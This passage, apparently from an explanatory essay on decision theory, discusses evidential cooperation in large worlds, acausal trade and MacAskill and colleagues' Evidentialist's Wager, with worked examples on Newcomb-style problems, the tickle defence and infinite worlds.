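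This inequality is close to the condition above. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other players are similar enough to cooperate can go into the same credences, so he doesn't need separate figures for *d*₁ and *d*₂. In the first case in the table, each type gets a weight of 1/2, so the gain is 1.5 and the loss 0.5. In the second, the other type gets a tenth of the weight of her own (1/11 against 10/11), so the gain is about 0.27 and the loss about 0.91. The main difference is that Treutlein compares a universe in which everyone follows the compromise with one in which nobody does, whereas the condition above starts from what one agent's choice indicates.

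One of his examples shows how much the agents might gain. Two types have equal resources, which they can spend on either type's values. Spending has diminishing returns, so that the value produced is the square root of the amount spent. If everyone gives a share *s* of their resources to the other type's values, and *p* is each player's credence that another player has the other type, then her expected value from each player is

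$$(1-p)\sqrt{1-s} + p\sqrt{s}$$

Without cooperation it would be 1 − *p*. Choosing the best *s* for each *p* gives these results:

| Credence *p* | Share given to the other type | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *p* falls, the gain shrinks roughly with its square, because a player who thinks that few others have the other type expects less help, and each type also gives less. Armstrong had already noticed this "double decrease". Treutlein finds that the gains are larger and fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic returns. So cooperation may be worthwhile even with a type that seems rare, if the first resources spent on a neglected value do a great deal of good.

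Treutlein also shows that the players can't reach an efficient result unless they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For example, suppose one agent can produce an extra unit of art by giving up one unit of relief from suffering, while another can produce three extra units of relief by giving up one unit of art. If the first makes two more units of art and the second makes one fewer, total art and total relief each rise by one unit. The agents missed this gain because they used different weights.

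They still have to settle on the weights. Oesterheld argues for weights that give every cooperator the same gain. Treutlein argues that setting the weights by putting all the utility functions on a common scale and adding them up can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would have had without an agreement. Agents who can't communicate might all pick it because it stands out among the alternatives.

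This leaves two problems. Nobody negotiates in ECL, so it is unclear what the players would do without an agreement, and the solution depends on this. A group of players may also do better by compromising only among themselves. Treutlein proves that there is always an arrangement no group would do better by leaving, if each group expects the remaining players to respond in the way that is worst for it. If the remaining players would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no such arrangement.

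Treutlein uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to show that cooperation can be stable. Such an equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's choices under which each player's act has the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. In Treutlein's model, any arrangement that is better for the players than one in which they all pursue only their own values can be one too. The result shows that cooperation is coherent, but also that many other arrangements are, and it gives no reason to think that our choices are correlated with those of distant agents in the required way.

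### Acausal trade and practical advice

ECL differs from acausal trade, in which agents model one another and make their own acts depend on what they find. Suppose Ann runs a detailed simulation of Ben and promotes his values only if the simulated Ben would promote hers. Ben does the same with a model of Ann. Neither affects the other, but each has a reason to be the kind of agent the other will help. They don't need to reason alike, as long as their models are accurate. In ECL, Ann needs only a general belief that agents who reason as she does exist and some idea of what they value, not a model of any particular agent. She also can't withhold help from a specific agent for failing to return it.

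Oesterheld thinks someone who accepts ECL should promote moral reflection, tolerance of many values and ordinary cooperation. Treutlein adds that campaigning for one's own values may become pointless, because it is evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. Oesterheld also thinks the most important step may be ensuring that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, since they will be better than we are at finding out what distant agents want. Treutlein warns that efforts to promote ECL could backfire by worsening other risks from AI.

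The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists several other pieces from 2023, including one on whether our choices are analogous to those of AI systems. The center did some of the research on ECL but does not currently consider it a priority.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually act on EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. If they are right, correlations with distant agents may matter even to altruists who don't accept EDT or a similar theory.

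They start with a moral version of Newcomb's problem. The visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. He is right 99% of the time. Counting each dose as one life,

$$V(\text{one box}) - V(\text{both boxes}) = 9.9 - 1.1 = 8.8$$

Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. Suppose the agent has only 1% credence in EDT and weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it. One-boxing then has 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in its favour, against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing, so she should take both.

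Now suppose that *N* other agents, at any distance in space or time, face the same problem. If her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by 1%, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to what is at stake according to EDT. According to CDT, they add nothing, because she can't affect them. With a credence *c* in EDT, she should take one box if

$$c\,(8.8 + 0.088N) > 1 - c$$

At *c* = 0.01, the two sides are equal when *N* is 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues think the actual value of *N* is likely to be far higher. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, and some of those future people will probably approach such decisions the way she does.

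The argument works only for an altruist. A selfish player doesn't care what is in anyone else's box, so the number of correlated agents doesn't change the stakes for her. The argument also assumes that someone who is unsure which theory is right should hedge rather than follow the theory she finds most plausible.

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging between CDT and EDT with cases in which one theory is indifferent. In one, the visible box is empty and the opaque box may contain $1,000,000. CDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking two, while EDT strongly favours one, so even someone who is 90% sure of CDT has nothing to lose by taking one box. In another case, an agent can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. Each theory implies that the agent should save the $5 and follow that theory straight away. But with lives at stake, it seems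 reckless not to buy the book. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT. This fits Nozick's belief that people's choices depend on the size of the prizes.

To hedge between the two theories, the agent needs a further theory of how to act when she is uncertain about decision theory, and she should presumably be uncertain about that theory too. The authors regard this regress as a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

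### Comparing the stakes

The calculation above assumes that a life counts equally under EDT and CDT. Such comparisons are often difficult for people who are torn between moral theories. For example, it is hard to say how many lives, as a consequentialist values them, would equal the wrongness of killing one person, as a deontologist judges it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT agree about how good each outcome is and disagree only about which probabilities to use. The agent can therefore take the value of outcomes from her moral views and use it in both calculations.

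A critic might reply that this favours EDT from the start. A similar dispute arises over total and average utilitarianism. If we treat the two theories as agreeing about a world with one inhabitant, then adding a unit of welfare to each of *n* people's lives counts *n* times as much on the total view, so the average view hardly ever determines the choice.

One reply describes a case in which a correlation lowers the stakes for EDT. An agent can take a visible $10,000 for a good charity, and an opaque box contains a further $20,000 for it if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to leave the visible money. Her evil twin, who is certain to choose as she does, faces the same choice with half the sums, and each dollar he gets goes to an anti-charity that undoes a dollar's worth of good. His presence cuts EDT's margin in favour of taking only the opaque box from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT still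 favours taking both by $10,000.

This shows that a common scale needn't always favour EDT, but an altruist with many correlated agents will rarely be in such a position. Suppose instead that we always weighted each theory in proportion to her credence in it, regardless of the stakes. Someone who was 99% sure of CDT would then always take both boxes, and distant agents would make no difference. But she would also take both if the visible box held only a stick of gum and the opaque one might hold a million doses of the cure. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to let the stakes count.

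Once distant agents count, it is hard to keep them from dominating the decision. If the agent's credence in EDT is one in a million, the same formula implies that she should take one box when *N* is above about 11.4 million, which is far below 10¹⁶. The wager then looks like Pascal's, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else, and many people distrust any argument of that form.

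Someone who thinks a case such as XOR blackmail refutes EDT may give EDT no credence. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that the wager also works for FDT, which recommends against paying the blackmailer. However, under FDT the only agents who matter to the wager are those whose choices depend on the same procedure as the chooser's, so a 1% correlation in behaviour may not be enough for it to work.

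The wager doesn't by itself support ECL. In the medical case, the correlated agents all do what the altruist wants when they take one box, whereas in ECL those who share her values give something up when they cooperate. In the first case in the table above, cooperating is better by 1,999 according to EDT and worse by 1 according to CDT. With a 1% credence in EDT, she should cooperate, since 1% of 1,999 (19.99) is more than 99% of 1 (0.99). In the second case, cooperating is worse according to both theories, so hedging between them doesn't change what she should do. The wager gives EDT more weight, but she still has to know how the agents' choices are correlated to work out which choice is better according to EDT.

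### How much a choice reveals

Carlsmith describes someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were as kind as the surviving records allow. As humans, she and the guards have very similar genes and some similar influences, so her being kind today would perhaps be slight evidence that they were kind then. A causal theorist will say that this evidence gives her no reason to be kind, however strong the correlation is. An evidential theorist can object only that the correlation is too weak to matter or doesn't exist.

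Nobody has measured such correlations, and nobody can observe distant agents to do so. The wager can succeed even if the correlations are weak, as the figure of 1,025 shows, but the agent also has to know their direction. If most of the others tend to do the opposite of what she does, one-boxing is evidence that fewer lives will be saved. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, unless she has some reason to think she is special, she should expect more agents to be like her than unlike her. It would also be a striking coincidence if the two groups balanced exactly. If most agents did tend to do the opposite, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be high.

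That reply works better for the wager than for ECL. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent has to estimate how much evidence her choice gives about what people with other values do, compared with people who share her values. There is some reason to expect a large difference, because people's values affect which arguments they notice and find persuasive, so an agent who wants the same things as she does is more likely to reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld argues that we do correlate with agents whose values differ from ours. But when *b* is 3, ECL works only if *d*₂ is at least about a third of *d*₁, and the existence of some correlation doesn't establish that.

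Like Leslie, Carlsmith considers a person whose voting is evidence that others will vote. The more she relies on unusual decision theory, the weaker her choice is as evidence about ordinary voters. It may be strong evidence only about the few people who share her interest in the subject, though in a large enough universe that group might still be enormous. Carlsmith nevertheless strongly suspects that acting on multiverse-wide correlations with our present understanding would look very misguided in hindsight, even if the underlying decision theory turned out to be right.

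The tickle defence raises a different difficulty. The better an agent knows her own reasoning and inclinations, the less evidence her choice adds, so both *d*₁ and *d*₂ shrink. In the first case in the table, if both fell from 0.001 to 0.000001, the expected gain would be 3 and the expected cost 2, so EDT would still recommend cooperating. To change that recommendation, self-knowledge would have to reduce both to below 0.0000005, which means removing more than 99.95% of the evidence, and it would have to remove even more if there were more agents.

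Eells, however, thought that a fully rational agent would have no such evidence left. If he was right, EDT gives such an agent no reason to cooperate with distant strangers or to take one box in the medical problem. Carlsmith notes that a version of EDT in which the tickle defence always worked might even defect against an exact copy, and he would then find the theory much less appealing. His objection doesn't show that the defence fails. FDT avoids the difficulty because it doesn't treat the agent's choice as evidence.

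### Infinite worlds

According to several leading cosmological theories, the universe is infinite, and every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often. An agent would then have infinitely many exact copies facing the same decision. In the medical problem, the copies save infinitely many lives if they all take one box, but they also save infinitely many if they all take both, since each then saves one. These totals are equal in ordinary arithmetic with infinite numbers, so EDT has no reason to prefer either act, even though having so many copies may seem to make the case for cooperating overwhelming.

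MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that Arntzenius adapted from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. We draw a region around the agent and let it grow without limit. An act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. One-boxing passes this test as long as agents like her outnumber agents unlike her in every large enough region. The stakes for EDT also grow with the region, while those for CDT stay the same, so any nonzero credence in EDT will eventually be enough for the wager. The same method would give ECL a usable condition if the ratio of *N*₂ to *N*₁ converged as the region grew.

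But the rule makes the answer depend on where people are. Suppose that, as we move outwards from the agent, we repeatedly meet two agents who choose as she does and then one who does the opposite. One-boxing is then better in every large region. Because there are infinitely many agents of each kind, we can rearrange them, without leaving anyone out, so that we repeatedly meet one who chooses as she does and then two who do the opposite. Two-boxing is now better in every large region, although the same people exist and each fares exactly as before.

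This conflicts with a principle most people find hard to deny, that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that anyone who accepts this principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their claim about an infinite universe to people who want to avoid such widespread incomparability. They think these people will probably hold a view that supports the wager.
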